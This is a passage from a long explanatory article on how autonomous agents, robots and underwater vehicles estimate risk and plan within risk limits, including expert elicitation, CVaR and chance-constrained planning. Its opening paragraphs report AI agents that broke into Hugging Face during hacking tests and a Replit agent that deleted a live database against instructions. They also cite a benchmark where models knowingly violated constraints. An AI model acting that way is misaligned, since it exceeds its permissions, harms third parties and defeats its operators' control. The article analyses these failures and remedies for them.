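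In the third incident, in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking skills broke into another company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI says that its researchers' work on safety and alignment grew by 77% between January and September, and that the growth picked up significantly after it responded to the incident.

Like the accidents to robots in space and under ice, these incidents show what can happen but not how often.

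### Misjudged risks and unauthorised goals

An agent may delete a database because it underestimates the danger, because it misunderstands what someone asked for, or because the deletion helps it reach a goal it has no permission to pursue. These causes need different remedies even though the damage is the same. Li and colleagues therefore classify failures by root cause and distinguish mistakes in carrying out a reasonable plan from misaligned goals.

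The Replit deletion looks most like a known hazard that the agent weighed badly. Deleting live data is an obvious danger, and nothing in Lemkin's account suggests that the agent was pursuing anything beyond the work he gave it. A rough calculation can prevent this kind of mistake. Suppose deleting a database saves ten minutes of tidying up, but there is a 1% chance that the database is live, and restoring it would take 100 hours. The average loss is one hour, six times the gain. The agent can check which database it is connected to in a few seconds. Lemkin had also forbidden any changes, so obeying him would have been enough, just as a fixed rule would have been enough for Waymo's cars at school buses. Replit's remedy, which lets the agent reach only a test database, protects the live one even if the agent neither weighs the risk nor follows instructions.

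Reasoning about risk helps only partly when an instruction is unclear or missing. "Delete the old customer records" could refer to copies in a test folder or to every customer who joined before a certain year. An agent that considers both readings can see that acting on one of them would do permanent harm, and ask before going further. The risk is harder to spot if compaction has removed an instruction altogether, because the agent can't tell that anything is missing. It could still hesitate before deleting thousands of items, because the size of the deletion is itself a reason for caution.

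The attack on Hugging Face is a different problem. A risk calculation depends on the agent's goal and on which outcomes it counts as bad. If an agent's only goal is a high score in a hacking test, and it doesn't count harm to another company as bad, the calculation may favour breaking in. More accurate estimates could even make such an agent more dangerous, because it might treat discovery as the main risk and choose a plan that is harder to notice.

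*A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents* (Su, Luo and colleagues, 2025) proposes agents that reason about risk using a constrained Markov decision process, in which an agent maximises its reward while keeping its expected costs within a limit. The designers could count every action outside the agent's permission as a cost and set the limit to zero. In theory, unauthorised actions would then be one more known risk, and an agent that really planned this way would rule out any action it knew to be forbidden.

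Today's language models don't reliably behave like that. Li and colleagues describe a benchmark, ODCV-Bench, in which leading models sometimes recognised that they were violating a constraint and went ahead anyway. These models already had the information that a better estimate of risk would have given them. Preventing this kind of failure depends on training agents to respect the limits they are given, and on restricting their access so that they can't take forbidden actions.

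## How is the risk of an action estimated and measured?

The calculation about deleting a database assumed a 1% chance that the database was live. An agent has to estimate that probability, then decide how much weight to give an unlikely disaster relative to the usual outcome. It can get one of these steps right and the other wrong.

### Judging the chance of losing Autosub3

In January 2009 the National Oceanography Centre in Southampton sent an underwater vehicle called Autosub3 beneath Pine Island Glacier in Antarctica. The centre had lost its predecessor, Autosub2, under another ice shelf, so it wanted to know beforehand how likely it was to lose Autosub3. It couldn't estimate this from past losses, because it had never lost Autosub3 and the recorded missions had all taken place in open water.

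It did have a record of 63 faults from 28 missions, and of ten more missions without a fault. In *Risk Analysis for Autonomous Underwater Vehicle Operations in Extreme Environments*, Brito, Griffiths and Challenor (2010) describe how eight experts from outside the centre judged the chance that each fault would lead to the loss of the vehicle. The experts gave separate answers for open water, coastal water, sea ice and ice shelves, because the danger from a fault depends on where it happens. For example, a network failure once made Autosub3 abort a mission and surface. One expert put the chance of loss after such a failure at 0.1% in open water and 80% under an ice shelf.

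The experts often disagreed. On another mission, the vehicle's homing system failed and it went out of control. The experts' estimates of the chance that this failure would cause the loss of the vehicle under an ice shelf ranged from 1% to 90% (Brito, Griffiths and Trembranis, 2008, *Eliciting Expert Judgment on the Probability of Loss of an AUV*). Some disagreements came from misunderstandings. When the crew found and fixed a loose rudder before launch, six experts put the risk below 1%, but two assumed that nobody had noticed the problem until the vehicle was under way. The analysts recommended that the experts review many of these answers, but built the model from the original ones.

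Brito and colleagues also had to combine the eight experts' answers into one. Weighting the average by each expert's confidence gives 48% for the homing fault. A geometric average, which multiplies the answers together and takes a root, gives 24%. They rejected the geometric average because a single answer of zero makes the result zero, so one expert could overrule the other seven. In open water, this would have happened with 35 of the 63 faults.

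An ordinary average of the experts' estimates can produce a figure that none of them believes. The analysts therefore sorted the experts into optimists and pessimists and built a separate model for each group. For ice shelves, they counted two optimists and six pessimists.

### From faults to a survival curve

The judgements were about how dangerous each fault was, but the centre also needed to estimate the chance of surviving a mission of a given length. It used a method that Kaplan and Meier published in 1958, which medical researchers use to estimate how long patients survive. The method works even when many records are incomplete. For example, a mission that ended safely after 40 kilometres still provides evidence about the risk over those 40 kilometres, though not beyond them.

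In the original method, a patient either dies or doesn't. Brito and colleagues changed it so that a fault could count as part of a loss. If nᵢ is the number of missions that got at least as far as fault i, and Pᵢ is the judged chance that this fault would cause a loss, the chance of surviving to distance r is

S(r) = (1 − P₁/n₁) × (1 − P₂/n₂) × …

with one factor for each fault that occurred before r. Here is the calculation for five missions with invented numbers and at most one fault each.

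| Mission ended or fault occurred at | Missions that got this far (n) | Judged chance of loss (P) | Factor (1 − P/n) | Chance of surviving beyond this point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km, fault | 5 | 50% | 0.90 | 90% |
| 40 km, no fault | 4 | – | 1 | 90% |
| 80 km, fault | 3 | 20% | 0.93 | 84% |
| 120 km, no fault | 2 | – | 1 | 84% |
| 200 km, fault | 1 | 30% | 0.70 | 59% |

The experts considered the last fault less dangerous than the first, but it lowers the curve by 25 points instead of 10, because only one mission got that far. So the far end of such a curve can depend on a single mission and a few experts' opinions of it.

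In Brito and Griffiths's *Results of Expert Judgments on the Faults and Risks with Autosub3*, the optimistic experts' survival curve for ice shelves drops by about ten percentage points in the first 30 kilometres and by only two in the next 70. On that curve, a vehicle that has survived the first 30 kilometres has about a 98% chance of surviving the next 70, since 0.88 divided by 0.90 is about 0.98.

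### A trial run before going under the ice

This suggested the simple precaution of first running Autosub3 for some distance in open water. Many of the early faults would then show up where the crew could still recover the vehicle, instead of under the glacier.

To calculate the benefit, the team replaced the stepped curve with a smooth Weibull curve, the kind Ord used for software agents. The failure rate may fall only because some missions start with a bad connector, but a trial run is still a good way to find the bad ones.

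The centre's director capped the chance of loss for each of four sets of missions. The minimum set included three missions of 60 kilometres under the ice shelf, and the desired set added three of 120 kilometres. Sea ice in front of the glacier would add 60 kilometres to each mission.

| Missions | Predicted chance of loss without precautions (optimists to pessimists) | Director's limit | Trial distance needed to meet it |
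|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum set, no sea ice | 26–56% | 10% | 28 km |
| Minimum set, sea ice | 40–81% | 17% | 33 km |
| Desired set, no sea ice | 53–86% | 20% | 43 km |
| Desired set, sea ice | 64–96% | 23% | 48 km |

Without precautions, even the optimists predicted risks far above the limits. The engineers redesigned a faulty actuator and removed that mission's faults from the data. They also assumed that ten short missions would go well, and looked for the shortest trial that would meet each limit, because a longer one would waste ship time. The final predictions therefore match the limits exactly, which makes them look more precise than they are. Brito and colleagues calculated the trial distances from the optimists' judgements alone, so they relied on two people for the most dangerous part of the journey.

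### The collision on mission 431

When the ship arrived, there was no sea ice, and the first three missions under the glacier went as planned. On the fourth, Autosub3 hit the ice 55 kilometres in. It damaged its nose and some of its instruments but returned to open water on its own.

The scientists wanted two more missions, partly because Autosub3 had just discovered a ridge about 300 metres high on the seabed. Three of the centre's own experts judged that a collision like this had a 58% chance of causing a loss. Brito and Griffiths added this to the model and estimated a risk of about 5% for each mission, or 9% for the two. The director approved both missions, and they succeeded. In total, the vehicle travelled 510 kilometres under the ice.

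The 9% was probably too low, even by the team's own model. The updated curve was

S(x) = exp(−(x/3055)^0.5716)

with x in kilometres. Brito and Griffiths describe a mission with 100 kilometres under the ice and a trial of 48 kilometres, but the curve gives 5% only if the trial counts as part of the 100. If the vehicle completes the trial and then travels 100 kilometres under the ice, the risk is about 8% per mission, or 15% for the two. The director might still have accepted that, but it is a different figure from the one the team gave him.

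Autosub3's safe return is weak evidence that the model was right. The missions it completed were roughly the desired set without sea ice. The vehicle had an 80% chance of returning if the true risk of loss was 20%, as the model predicted with precautions, and a 47% chance if it was 53%, the optimists' figure without precautions. A safe return was therefore less than twice as likely in the first case as in the second.

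### The trouble with one vehicle's history

A record of faults only includes faults that have happened. The experts could imagine what a jammed rudder in open water would have led to under a glacier, but they had no record of Autosub3 failing to avoid an ice ceiling, because it had never been under one. A fault of this kind nearly ended the campaign.

A vehicle's fault history can also make it look less reliable than it is. Many of Autosub3's missions were tests meant to improve its reliability, and Brito and Griffiths write that the team tested it severely. Engineers may also have repaired some of the recorded faults since then.

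Including other vehicles would provide more data, but less relevant data. Only one of Autosub2's 50 recorded faults was mechanical, compared with 20 of Autosub3's 67 by mid-2008. Human error caused 22% of Autosub2's faults and about 10% of Autosub3's. If two vehicles from the same institution fail in such different ways, another manufacturer's fault record could be a poor guide.

The result also depends on who judges the faults. Griffiths had first assessed them all himself, which critics called too insular. By his estimates, a trial of 25 kilometres would have been enough, about half the distance needed for the longest set of missions according to the outside experts' judgements.

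### Were the optimists or the pessimists right?

A later vehicle, Nereid-UI, let researchers compare experts' judgments with results. It was new and had no history of faults to judge, so five experts instead considered 113 possible failures in its design, as Brito and Chang (2018) describe in *On the Reliability of Experts' Assessments for Autonomous Underwater Vehicle Risk*. A fault tree, a diagram of how small failures combine into large ones, turned their answers into a chance of failure on a 20-hour journey under ice. The optimists' figure was 55% and the pessimists' was 91%. If the failure rate is constant, these figures become 18% and 45% for a five-hour journey.

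Nereid-UI then made 16 dives, and 15 succeeded. The optimists' figure predicts about 13 successes and the pessimists' about nine, so the optimists were closer. Brito and Chang conclude the opposite, because they compare the predictions with six successes instead of 15. They got the six by calculating the chance of exactly 15 successes in 16 dives, which is 38%, and multiplying it by 16 as if it were the share of dives that succeeded.

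The comparison is fairer if it accounts for the length of the dives, because nine of the 16 lasted about two hours or less. Together, the dives lasted roughly 55 hours. The optimists' rate implies 2.2 failures over that time, and the pessimists' rate implies 6.6. The one actual failure was a dive that ended almost at once because of a software setting, and the vehicle dived again later that year.

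The optimists still do better in this comparison, but it doesn't show who is right about ice, because the experts were judging journeys under ice and at least four of the dives were short tests of launching and recovering the vehicle. The comparison also matters for Autosub3, because Brito and Chang report that the optimists' model informed the decisions to send it to Antarctica in 2009 and 2013.

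### Learning risk from sensor data

Experts can't judge every patch of ground a rover meets, but a robot can learn from its own sensors how often things go badly. For example, a rover can photograph the ground ahead, drive over it, and measure slip by comparing how far its wheels turned with how far it moved. After collecting thousands of photos paired with slip measurements, it can train a model to predict slip from a photo.

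A model that predicts only the average slip would miss the danger, because two kinds of sand may have the same average while only one of them sometimes traps a wheel. Quantile regression can instead estimate the level that slip exceeds only 5% of the time. Training penalises a prediction that is too low 19 times as heavily as one that is too high by the same amount, which pushes the prediction up until only about one measurement in 20 exceeds it. Repeating this for other percentages roughly shows the full range of outcomes for each kind of ground.

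The same idea applies to obstacles that a robot can't locate exactly. Akella and colleagues suggest using the negative of the distance to the nearest obstacle as the cost, which rises as the robot gets closer. Sensor noise then produces a spread of possible costs.

A rover can collect thousands of examples of slipping but at most one of getting stuck permanently. Sensor data are therefore best for measuring frequent, minor problems that warn of worse ones. People still have to judge how a wheel that slips by 60% might lead to the loss of the rover, much as the experts did for Autosub3's faults.

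### Four ways to sum up the same risk

Once an agent has probabilities, it needs a way to compare its options. The loss from an action, Z, depends on chance. Four common methods reduce Z to a single number.

The *expected cost* is the average, with each possible cost weighted by its probability:

E[Z] = p₁z₁ + p₂z₂ + …

The *worst case* is the largest cost that can occur, however unlikely it is.

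The *value at risk* at level α is the smallest amount that the cost exceeds with probability α or less:

VaR_α(Z) = min{z : P(Z > z) ≤ α}

The *conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, is the average cost in the worst fraction α of outcomes. Mathematically, it is the average of the value at risk over all levels from 0 to α:

CVaR_α(Z) = (1/α) ∫₀^α VaR_τ(Z) dτ

Some authors write 95% where this definition has 5%, but they mean the same part of the distribution.

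Suppose action A usually costs 10 but has a 1% chance of costing 1,000, and action B always costs 22. The expected cost of A is 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 1,000, or 19.9. Its 5% value at risk is only 10, because the chance of a higher cost is 1%, which is less than 5%. Its CVaR is the average of the worst 5% of outcomes, which are the 1% that cost 1,000 and another 4% that cost 10. That average is (0.01 × 1,000 + 0.04 × 10) / 0.05, or 208.

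| Measure | Action A | Action B | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 19.9 | 22 | A |
| Worst case | 1,000 | 22 | B |
| 5% value at risk | 10 | 22 | A |
| 5% CVaR | 208 | 22 | B |

A has both the lower expected cost and the lower value at risk, but only the expected cost takes the accident into account, and by that measure A is only slightly better. If the accident cost a billion instead of 1,000, the expected cost would rise to about ten million, but the 5% value at risk would still be 10. A chance constraint, which limits how often a cost may exceed a threshold, also doesn't measure how far the cost exceeds it. This matters little if every failure is equally bad, as when a vehicle is either lost or not.

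Akella and colleagues also describe CVaR, in a footnote, as the average of all costs at or above the value at risk. This shortcut works when costs vary smoothly but fails for A. A's value at risk is 10, and every possible cost of A is at least that, so the shortcut averages all of them and gives the expected cost, 19.9, instead of 208. A programmer who used it here would unintentionally make the agent risk-neutral.

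The choice of level matters less in this example than the choice of measure. The CVaR of A is 10 + 9.9/α for any α of at least 1%, so B has the lower CVaR at every level below 82.5%. The estimated probability matters more. A has the lower expected cost if the chance of an accident is 1%, but not if it is 1.3%. Experts whose estimates for a single fault range from 1% to 90% can't distinguish between those two probabilities. On the 5% CVaR, B is better unless the chance of an accident is below about one in 1,650.

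### A certification agency for robots

*How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (Majumdar and Pavone, 2017) uses an imagined Robot Certification Agency to decide which of these measures are reasonable. Before an owner can use a robot, the agency requires a deposit large enough to satisfy it that the owner can cover any costs the robot incurs. The size of the deposit is the measured risk. A risk-neutral agency would ask for the expected cost, and a very cautious one would ask for the worst-case cost.

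Majumdar and Pavone first assume that all costs are in money, and then propose six axioms that a sensible agency should follow:

1. *Monotonicity.* If one robot never costs more than another, whatever happens, its deposit should not be larger.
2. *Translation invariance.* A fixed extra charge should raise the deposit by exactly that charge.
3. *Positive homogeneity.* If every cost doubles, the deposit should double.
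4. *Subadditivity.* The deposit for two robots together should not exceed the sum of their separate deposits, because one may do well when the other does badly.
5. *Comonotone additivity.* If the costs of two robots always rise and fall together, there is no such benefit, and the deposits should simply add up.
6. *Law invariance.* Two robots with the same probabilities of the same costs should need the same deposit.

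A popular measure, which adds the variance to the average cost to penalise uncertainty, breaks the first of these. Majumdar and Pavone give an example with four equally likely outcomes, in which one controller's costs are 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the other's are 2, 2, 3 and 4. The first controller is never worse, but its costs are more spread out, so it scores 3.75 while the second scores 3.44, and a robot that minimises this score picks the second.

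Action A shows how value at risk breaks the fourth axiom. At the 5% level, an owner who runs A once needs a deposit of 10, so six owners who each run it once deposit 60 in total. If one owner instead runs it six times, independently, the chance of at least one accident is 1 − 0.99⁶, or 5.9%, which is just over the 5% that the measure excludes. The deposit rises to 1,050, enough to cover one accident and five ordinary runs. The owner could avoid most of this by registering each run separately, although the danger would be the same. With the 5% CVaR, six separate deposits total 1,248 and a joint one is about 1,079, so the axiom holds.

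This is a serious defect for an agent that works for a long time. If the agent judges its actions one at a time by the 5% value at risk, it will assign A a loss of 10 every time and always prefer A to B. After a hundred such choices, the chance that it has had at least one accident is 63%.

Financial regulators have already dealt with this problem. Majumdar and Pavone note that in 2014 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision changed its guidelines for banks from value at risk to conditional value at risk (CVaR).

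The expected cost, the worst case, and any weighted average of CVaRs at different levels also satisfy all six axioms. The axioms therefore rule out some inconsistent ways of being cautious but don't determine how cautious to be. Majumdar and Pavone suggest that a robot could learn this from how people judge risks in the same setting.

Some of the axioms are also debatable. Majumdar and Pavone defend the third as a change of units, since counting in cents instead of dollars should change nothing important, but the axiom also covers a robot that actually does ten times as much damage. An owner who could easily pay for the smaller accident might go bankrupt after the larger one, and could reasonably treat it as more than ten times as bad. Majumdar and Pavone also doubt whether the fourth and fifth axioms make sense for low-level control. A humanoid robot can't treat keeping its body upright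 and keeping its gaze steady as separate tasks, so it is unclear what separate deposits for them would mean.

### When a robot changes its mind

An agent that uses CVaR more than once can also get inconsistent results. Suppose a robot accepts a plan only if the average cost in the worst two thirds of outcomes is at most 10. At noon it will learn whether the road is dry or wet, which are equally likely. If the road is dry, the plan costs 10. If it is wet, the plan has a two-thirds chance of costing 0 and a one-third chance of costing 20.

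Suppose a robot measures a plan's risk by averaging the worst two-thirds of its equally likely losses. By noon it will know whether the road is dry or wet. On a dry road all three possible losses are 10, so the risk is 10. On a wet road they are 20, 0 and 0, and the worst two also average 10. The robot accepts a risk of 10, so it will approve the plan at noon in either case. But in the morning, before it knows the road's condition, it has to consider all six losses together. The worst four average 12.5, which is above its limit, so it rejects a plan that it is certain to approve at noon.

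Majumdar and Pavone recommend working backwards. The robot first finds the risk it will measure at noon, which is 10 in either case, and then calculates the morning's risk from those two figures, which is also 10. This makes its decisions consistent over time. But the result is a CVaR of CVaRs, which after hundreds of steps is much harder for an operator to understand than "the average of the worst 5% of missions".

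### Putting a price on harm

Majumdar and Pavone assume that every cost is in money because this gives the deposit a clear meaning and might help with insurance. The assumption is easier to accept for a dented bumper than for a death. A deposit can only show that the owner is able to pay after an accident. The money can compensate a family without making up for their loss, so the owner's ability to pay doesn't settle whether the robot should take the risk.

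Adding everything up in money also hides who benefits from an action and who bears its risk. Suppose a faster route is certain to save a delivery company 500 dollars over a year but adds 400 dollars to the compensation it expects to pay injured pedestrians. The company's expected cost falls by 100 dollars, so a robot that minimises expected cost takes the faster route, even though pedestrians face more danger and get none of the savings.

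A designer could set a separate limit on the probability of injuries instead of putting a dollar value on them. Defenders of pricing can reply that such a limit still implies a price without stating it. If a shortcut saves two dollars per trip and adds a one-in-a-million chance of killing someone, allowing it means accepting one death, on average, for every two million dollars saved, and forbidding it means giving up that amount for each death prevented.

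That reply is arithmetically correct, but a separate limit still changes what the robot does. With a single total in money, a large enough saving can justify any amount of danger to other people, whereas no saving can take the robot past a separate limit. The people at risk can also see that limit and object to it.

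## How does an agent plan within a limit on risk?

A *risk bound* is the highest probability of failure that a plan is allowed to have. Engineers write it Δ, and they call the requirement to stay at or below it a *chance constraint*. The agent looks for the plan that uses the fewest resources or earns the most reward among those that meet the constraint.

In the summer of 2012, engineers and scientists met in Pasadena to discuss how spacecraft could still reach their goals when the spacecraft or their surroundings behaved unexpectedly. The workshop's final report, the Keck Institute for Space Studies' *Engineering Resilient Space Systems*, gives the example of a Venus explorer that would have very little time to do its science. According to Ono and colleagues, the workshop concluded that several future missions, including one to a comet and one to Saturn, would benefit from weighing risks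 on board. It also chose chance-constrained planning as a core part of a proposed system called the Resilient Spacecraft Executive. McGhan and colleagues later built a simple version of this system, with which a simulated rover drove around an unmapped obstacle and coped with a weakening motor.

### Three layers of decisions

The Resilient Spacecraft Executive has three layers. The deliberative layer is the slowest and looks furthest ahead. Operators give it goals and an acceptable level of risk instead of the usual list of commands. It plans a route on a coarse map made from orbit, sets waypoints along it, and works out how much power the rover may use to reach each one.

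The habitual layer receives these waypoints and finds a path to each on a more detailed map made from the ground. It uses routines that engineers prepared and checked beforehand, much as a person can drive a familiar road without thinking about it. The reflexive layer runs the motors with the kind of control software that spacecraft already have. A separate program, the state estimator, estimates the condition of the rover and its surroundings for all three layers.

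In this version, only the deliberative layer works with the risk bound. It turns the bound into a power limit, which the habitual layer can check quickly. If the habitual layer can't find a path within that limit, it stops the rover and requests a new plan. If the deliberative layer can't find a plan within the risk bound, it calls the operators.

Designers can move decisions between layers. On dangerous ground, the deliberative layer might plan every path, which would make the rover flexible but slow. On easy ground, the habitual layer could choose the path by itself. The rover would then drive faster but might have to backtrack when it met an obstacle.

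### Finding the best plan under a bound

Ono and colleagues developed a way to calculate such plans, called chance-constrained dynamic programming. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a rover is driving to a junction, where it has an 80% chance of finding clear air and a 20% chance of finding dust. From there it can take a short route home in 10 minutes or a long route in 30. On the long route, the chance of losing the rover is 0.1% in any weather. On the short route, it is 0.2% in clear air and 2% in dust. The operators want the rover home quickly, but they accept at most a 0.5% chance of losing it.

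In general terms, the planner has to

minimise the expected cost, subject to P(the agent stays safe at every step) ≥ 1 − Δ

Ordinary dynamic programming can't handle this, because it adds up costs one step at a time and the chance of surviving every step is not a sum. Ono and colleagues therefore replace the constraint with a stricter one:

P(unsafe at step 1) + P(unsafe at step 2) + … + P(unsafe at step N) ≤ Δ

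The sum is never less than the actual risk, so any plan that meets the new constraint also meets the original one. The new constraint is only slightly stricter when Δ is small. If failures at different steps are independent, the sum exceeds the actual risk by an amount on the order of Δ², or about a hundredth of a percentage point for a 1% bound.

The next step is to attach a price, λ, to failure, in the same units as the other costs. The planner now minimises

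expected cost + λ × (sum of the step probabilities)

It solves this backwards, starting from the last decision. For each state x at step k, it finds the action u with the lowest total:

J_k(x) = min over u of { g_k(x, u) + λ I_k(x) + E[J_{k+1}(next state)] }

Here g_k is the cost of the action, I_k is 1 if the state is unsafe and 0 if it is safe, and the last term is the average cost of everything that follows.

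Suppose the planner tries a λ of 500 minutes. In dust, the short way comes to 10 + 0.02 × 500 = 20 minutes, and the long way comes to 30 + 0.001 × 500 = 30.5 minutes. The short way's total is lower, and the gap is even larger in clear air. But a rover that always takes the short way has a total risk of 0.8 × 0.2% + 0.2 × 2% = 0.56%, which is over the bound.

The planner therefore raises λ to 2,000 minutes. In dust, time plus the risk penalty is now 50 minutes for the short way and 32 for the long way, so the rover should take the long way. In clear air, the sum for the short way is 14 minutes, which is still better than the long way. This policy has a total risk of 0.18%, which meets the bound, and an average time of 14 minutes.

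A real problem needs more rounds. The planner raises λ if the plan is too risky and lowers it if the plan is safer than it needs to be, until the range of possible values for λ is narrow enough. At the start, the planner also checks whether the plan with a λ of zero meets the bound. If it does, the planner can stop there. It also checks the safest plan, and if even that exceeds the bound, no solution exists. The safest plan in this example has a risk of 0.1%, so a bound of 0.05% would be impossible to meet.

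The result is a policy, "take the short way if it is clear and the long way if it is dusty", rather than a fixed route. Engineers can calculate the policy beforehand and store it as a table, so a spacecraft with a slow computer only has to look up each action.

### A simulated landing on Mars

Ono and colleagues tested the method on a simulated landing at East Margaritifer, a real site on Mars. The lander corrects its aim three times on the way down, by up to 3,000, 20 and 6 metres, and random errors push it off target each time. It must not land on steep slopes or rocks. The planner tries to minimize the distance the rover must drive after landing to visit a set number of science targets. The map is two kilometres square, and the planner treats every square metre as a separate state, which makes four million states at each step.

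| Risk bound | Best place to aim for | Average drive after landing | λ | Calculated chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Near target D | 637.8 m | 725.2 m | 0.990% |
| 0.1% | Near target E | 644.8 m | 801.0 m | 0.016% |
| 0.01% | Near target E | 645.5 m | 910.5 m | 0.0094% |

With the 0.1% bound, the plan uses only about a sixth of its allowed risk. The ground near D has more obstacles, and as λ rises, the best aim jumps from D to E, so no value of λ gives a risk of exactly 0.1%. The junction example has a similar gap in risk, between 0.56% and 0.18%. On Mars the gap hardly matters, because by Ono and colleagues' error bound, using the spare risk could have saved at most 0.67 metres of driving.

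The table also shows that tightening the bound from 1% to 0.01% at this site adds less than eight metres to the average drive. A team that saw these figures would be unlikely to choose 1%, so it is worth solving the problem for several bounds before choosing one.

In a separate path-planning test, Ono and colleagues ran each plan 10,000 times. With bounds of 10%, 1% and 0.1%, the simulated vehicle failed in 8.05%, 0.81% and 0.06% of runs. The plans were slightly more cautious than necessary, as expected from using the sum. But the simulation drew its random errors from the same probabilities that the planner used, so it tested the mathematics without checking whether those probabilities were accurate.

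The method assumes that those probabilities are known, that the agent observes its state exactly, and that the number of steps is fixed. An earlier Mars planner, described in *A Risk-Constrained Multi-Stage Decision Making Approach to the Architectural Analysis of Planetary Missions* (Kuwata, Pavone and Balaram, 2012), had no reliable figures for the errors of two new landing technologies. It averaged over the errors during entry, which engineers understood fairly well, and assumed the worst case for the later stages. This is a reasonable compromise if the worst case has a limit, but it can rule out landing sites that are quite safe.

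### Would a large penalty do instead?

λ is itself a penalty for failure, so a critic could ask why a designer can't just choose a large one and do without Δ. Ono and colleagues reply that such a penalty is arbitrary, and that the people responsible for a mission usually want an explicit limit on the probability of failure. Majumdar and Pavone warn that adjusting costs to make a robot more careful can turn into "cost function hacking".

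In the Mars results, raising λ by about a tenth, from 725 to 801 metres, cut the chance of failure by a factor of 60, an effect that would be hard to guess without doing the calculation. λ is only the penalty at which the plan happens to meet a 1% bound, not a measure of the rover's value. At 725 metres, the planner treats a crash as no worse than a safe landing with 725 metres left to drive, which no mission team believes.

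The critic can use the same table to reply. Raising λ never makes the plan riskier, so any penalty above 910.5 metres would have kept the chance of failure below 0.01%. A team that valued its rover at a million metres of driving would have landed at least that safely without choosing Δ.

Reducing risk sometimes takes much more time. At the junction, any penalty for losing the rover above 20,000 minutes, or about two weeks, makes it take the long way even in clear air. This raises the average journey from 14 minutes to 30 and lowers the risk only from 0.18% to 0.1%. If losing the rover would set the work back by more than two weeks, the longer journey is worth it on average, and a bound of 0.5% was too loose. But if the designer picked a huge penalty just to be safe, the rover is wasting time.

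The two methods are therefore more useful together. A team can choose a bound, calculate λ, and compare that penalty with the loss a failure would cause. If λ is far too low, as in the Mars example, the team has a reason to tighten the bound. A λ far above the value of the rover and its future work suggests that the team is giving up too much for safety.

### Dividing the risk among parts of a plan

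*Risk allocation* means dividing the limit on a plan's total risk among its parts. McGhan and colleagues give the example of a rover that has to visit two science targets and learns more the closer it gets to each. If the danger is about the same at both but the second is more interesting, the rover should stay farther from the first and take more risk to get close to the second.

Suppose the rover may take a total risk of 1%. If it takes δ₁ per cent at the first target and δ₂ per cent at the second, its scientific return is

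10√δ₁ + 20√δ₂

Because of the square roots, each extra bit of risk adds less return than the one before. An even split of 0.5% each returns 7.1 + 14.1 = 21.2. The best split, 0.2% and 0.8%, returns 4.5 + 17.9 = 22.4.

The even split can be improved because extra risk would add return at a rate of 7.1 per percentage point at the first target and 14.1 at the second, so moving some risk from the first to the second raises the total. At the best split, both rates are 11.2, and moving risk between the targets gains nothing more. This common rate is λ again, here measuring how much more science the rover could return per percentage point of extra risk. With the best split, the rover could also match the even split's return of 21.2 at a total risk of 0.9% instead of 1%.

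An even split can be much more wasteful than a 5% gain in science suggests. To keep the calculation simple, McGhan and colleagues' simplified planner divided its bound equally among all the obstacles on the map. With ten obstacles and a bound of 1%, each gets 0.1%. If only two of them are near the route, the other eight shares go unused, and the rover drives as cautiously as if its bound were 0.2%. The full system would build on the iterative risk allocation algorithm, which moves unused risk to the parts of the plan that need it.

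### When the agent is unsure of its state

A rover often can't tell whether the ground ahead is firm. It can still plan from a *belief state*, which lists the possible states and the probability of each.

Suppose there is a 10% chance of soft sand ahead, and a rover that drives onto soft sand has a 10% chance of getting stuck for good (these numbers are invented). Driving on then carries a 1% risk of getting stuck. The rover's camera software gives a warning for 80% of soft sand, but also for 10% of firm ground. After a warning, the chance of sand rises to 47% and the risk of driving on rises to 4.7%. Without a warning, the chance of sand falls to 2.4% and the risk falls to 0.24%. If the rover looks first and makes a safe detour after any warning, its overall risk is 0.2%. A limit of 0.5% would therefore allow this plan but rule out driving straight on.

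*RAO\** (Rodrigues Quemel e Assis Santana, Thiébaux and Williams, 2016) describes an algorithm that finds such plans. It searches forward from the current belief state, with a branch for each action and then for each observation that could follow. This tree quickly becomes too large to explore completely, so the algorithm uses rough estimates for the parts it hasn't reached. One estimate guides the search towards rewarding actions. The other never exceeds a branch's true risk, so the algorithm discards any branch where this estimate is above the bound.

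An optimistic estimate can safely rule out branches, but it can't show that the remaining ones are acceptable. *Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning* (2022) points out that an action can pass this test and still break the constraint. The danger is greatest if the search has to stop early. *Expectation Optimization with Probabilistic Guarantees in POMDPs with Discounted-sum Objectives* (2018) gives an example with a risk bound of two thirds. The algorithm counts the risk of an unexplored branch as zero, so it estimates the plan's total risk at one quarter when it is actually three quarters. An agent that may have to act before finishing its search therefore also needs an estimate that errs on the high side.

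*Vulcan* (Ayton and Williams, 2018) adds that RAO\* is fast on very large problems if it has good estimates, but that these are hard to supply in unfamiliar surroundings. The paper's algorithm samples possible futures at random and needs only a rough idea of a good action in each state. But it is designed for agents that can observe their state, so it doesn't replace RAO\* for the rover that is unsure about the sand.

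### When faults interrupt the plan

*Safe Mission-Level Path Planning for Exploration of Lunar Shadowed Regions* (Lamarre, Malhotra and Kelly, 2024) considers a solar-powered rover that has faults at random. In the main simulation, set in Cabeus Crater near the Moon's south pole, a fault occurs every five kilometres on average and stops the rover for ten hours. A fault that might be harmless in sunlight can be fatal in shadow, because the rover may miss its last chance to recharge.

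If faults occur at a constant rate α per kilometre, the chance of driving d kilometres without one is e^(−αd). For one 240-metre square of the map, this is about 95%. Because planning for every possible sequence of faults would take far too long, Lamarre and colleagues first calculate a recovery policy, which gives the rover's best chance of reaching safety from any place, time and battery level. They then search backwards from the sites the rover should visit, assuming that after any fault the rover will abandon its route and follow the recovery policy. This gives a risk for every point along the route.

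A planner that ignored faults chose a route on which the rover's risk reached 23%. Given a 2% limit on risk, the new planner found a route that was only about half a kilometre and two hours longer, and the risk on it never rose above 1.7%.

In practice, after a fault the rover looks for a new route with the same 2% bound, and retreats only if there is none. In 10,000 simulated missions, Lamarre and colleagues' method lost the rover 1.5% of the time, against 0.8% for Ono and colleagues' method. The average scores were almost the same, 2.77 and 2.79 respectively, with one point for each site visited, out of five. Ono and colleagues' method took two hours to produce its first plan, against half an hour for Lamarre and colleagues' method, and it becomes impractical on larger maps.

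Renewing the bound after each fault also weakens the guarantee. Suppose every mission has a fault, and retreating afterwards carries a 1% risk in half of them and a 3% risk in the other half. The original plan then has an overall risk of exactly 2%. But after the milder fault, the rover may choose a new route with a 2% risk instead of retreating at 1%, which raises the overall risk to 2.5%. The simulated missions stayed below 2%, but renewing the bound doesn't guarantee that.

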